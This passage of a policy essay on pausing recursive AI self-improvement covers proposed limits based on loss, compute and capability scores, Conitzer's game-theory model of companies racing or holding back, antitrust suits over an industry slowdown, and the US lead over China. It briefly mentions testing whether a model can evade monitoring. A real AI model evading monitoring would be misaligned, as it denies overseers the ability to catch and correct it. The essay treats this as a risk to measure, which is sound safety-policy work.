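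Perplexity would therefore be useful as an early warning but inadequate as the limit itself, because a low loss is a good reason to stop and run tests but a high loss shows very little about safety. A rule that stopped a developer when any one of several measures crossed its threshold would answer much of Kaplan's criticism, because capability gained through reinforcement learning would show up in the Epoch score. Kaplan proposes a similar mixture, which would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside evaluators and a waiting period.

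Computing power would be easier for outsiders to check than capability, but it has become a poor substitute for it. Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, the level at which California's and New York's AI laws begin to treat a model as frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that level in any single training run.

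### Conitzer's game

Even a perfect measure would not give companies a reason to respect the limit. Conitzer models this as a game between two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Whoever proceeds gets a benefit of 1, and each self-improvement process causes expected damage *r* to both players. If the risks add up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B proceeds | B holds back |
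|---|---|---|
| **A proceeds** | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| **A holds back** | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

A gains 1 − *r* by proceeding, whatever B does. As long as *r* is below 1, proceeding is therefore the dominant strategy, the better choice in every case. If both proceed, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players proceed although both would prefer that neither did.

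Conitzer then assumes that the risks don't add up at all, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Two processes are then no more dangerous than one, so if both players proceed, each gets 1 − *r* instead of 1 − 2*r*. If *r* is above 1, a player whose rival holds back should hold back too. But a player whose rival proceeds should also proceed, because the danger is the same either way and proceeding brings the benefit. The outcome is therefore stable if both hold back or both proceed.

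| Damage *r* | If risks add up | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both proceed and gain | Both proceed and gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both proceed and lose | Both proceed and gain |
| Above 1 | Both hold back | Both hold back, or both proceed |

Conitzer illustrates the last case with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one will light them anyway, the other may as well enjoy candles too. He suggests that both could end up lighting candles because they had always lit small ones safely, and then only big ones were for sale. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

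He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. If the second process adds half as much damage as the first, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma between 2/3 and 1. Both outcomes are stable between 1 and 2, and above 2 each player should hold back whatever the other does. How much the second process adds depends largely on whether the two systems would fail for the same reasons. Companies that train similar models in similar ways probably share many of their risks, which favours the second version.

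### What the game implies for holding back alone

In this game, holding back means not starting self-improvement. A company that keeps its best model from customers but uses it to build the next one counts as proceeding.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that holds back alone does worse, but its rival gains more than it loses. At *r* = 3/4, a company that stops while its rival continues gets −3/4 instead of −1/2, and the rival gets +1/4 instead of −1/2. The rival still has no reason to follow, so only an enforceable agreement or a law would keep both from proceeding. OpenAI's pause in September fits the case of a company holding back alone, since the company says it came at "a real competitive cost".

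If risks add up and *r* is above 1, proceeding hurts a company more than it helps, so the company should stop regardless of what its rivals do, even without an agreement. A company that believes the damage to itself is this large can't justify proceeding by pointing to its rivals.

In the version where risks don't add up, holding back is pointless if the rival is certain to proceed, because the danger stays the same and the company gives up its benefit. But unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back can change what the rival does, because a rival that sees and believes the restraint does better by holding back too. A company should hold back if the chance that its rival proceeds is below 1 − 1/*r*, which is 1/3 when *r* is 3/2 and 90% when *r* is 10. Visible pauses and outside inspectors are most useful in this version, and a pause that nobody can check is much less useful.

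Publishing a self-improving system adds developers to the race. With five developers whose risks add up, all of them lose by racing once *r* exceeds 1/5, compared with 1/2 when there are two developers. Howard's proposal would restrict only the laboratory with the best model, leaving the other four free to proceed.

The model leaves out a lot, including repeated play, in which a company could punish a rival for breaking an agreement. It also assumes everyone has the same *r*, although people disagree about its value. Clune thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, while most people at the FAR.AI event would have put *r* well above 3/2. A company that believes *r* is 1/4 has no reason to sign even a well-designed agreement.

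### Antitrust and China

An agreement between companies may also be illegal, because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry should slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google supported him that day. Six days later, according to Infobae, four paying subscribers sued their four companies, alleging that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would restrict improvements to their products. The suit may fail, because supporting an idea in public is much less than agreeing to carry it out, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about any more definite commitment.

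Competition law causes the most difficulty in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where public statements aren't enough and companies need a binding agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could adopt individually, which is probably safer legally. But individual limits are stable only if each company expects to do better by keeping its own. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Infobae makes the same point more critically, noting that a company loses market share if it slows down alone but not if its competitors slow down too. Both an honest safety agreement and a cartel would protect market share in this way.

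A statute would avoid much of the problem, because a company that obeys a law has not made a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that think the risk is small. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work this way. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

That lead may be less fragile than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. When American companies delay a release, Chinese companies have to wait longer for a new model to learn from, so a delay may shrink the lead only a little. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink it more, but probably not eliminate it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never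 Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that better estimates would settle the matter. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before it slows down, but none of them could say clearly how far would be enough.
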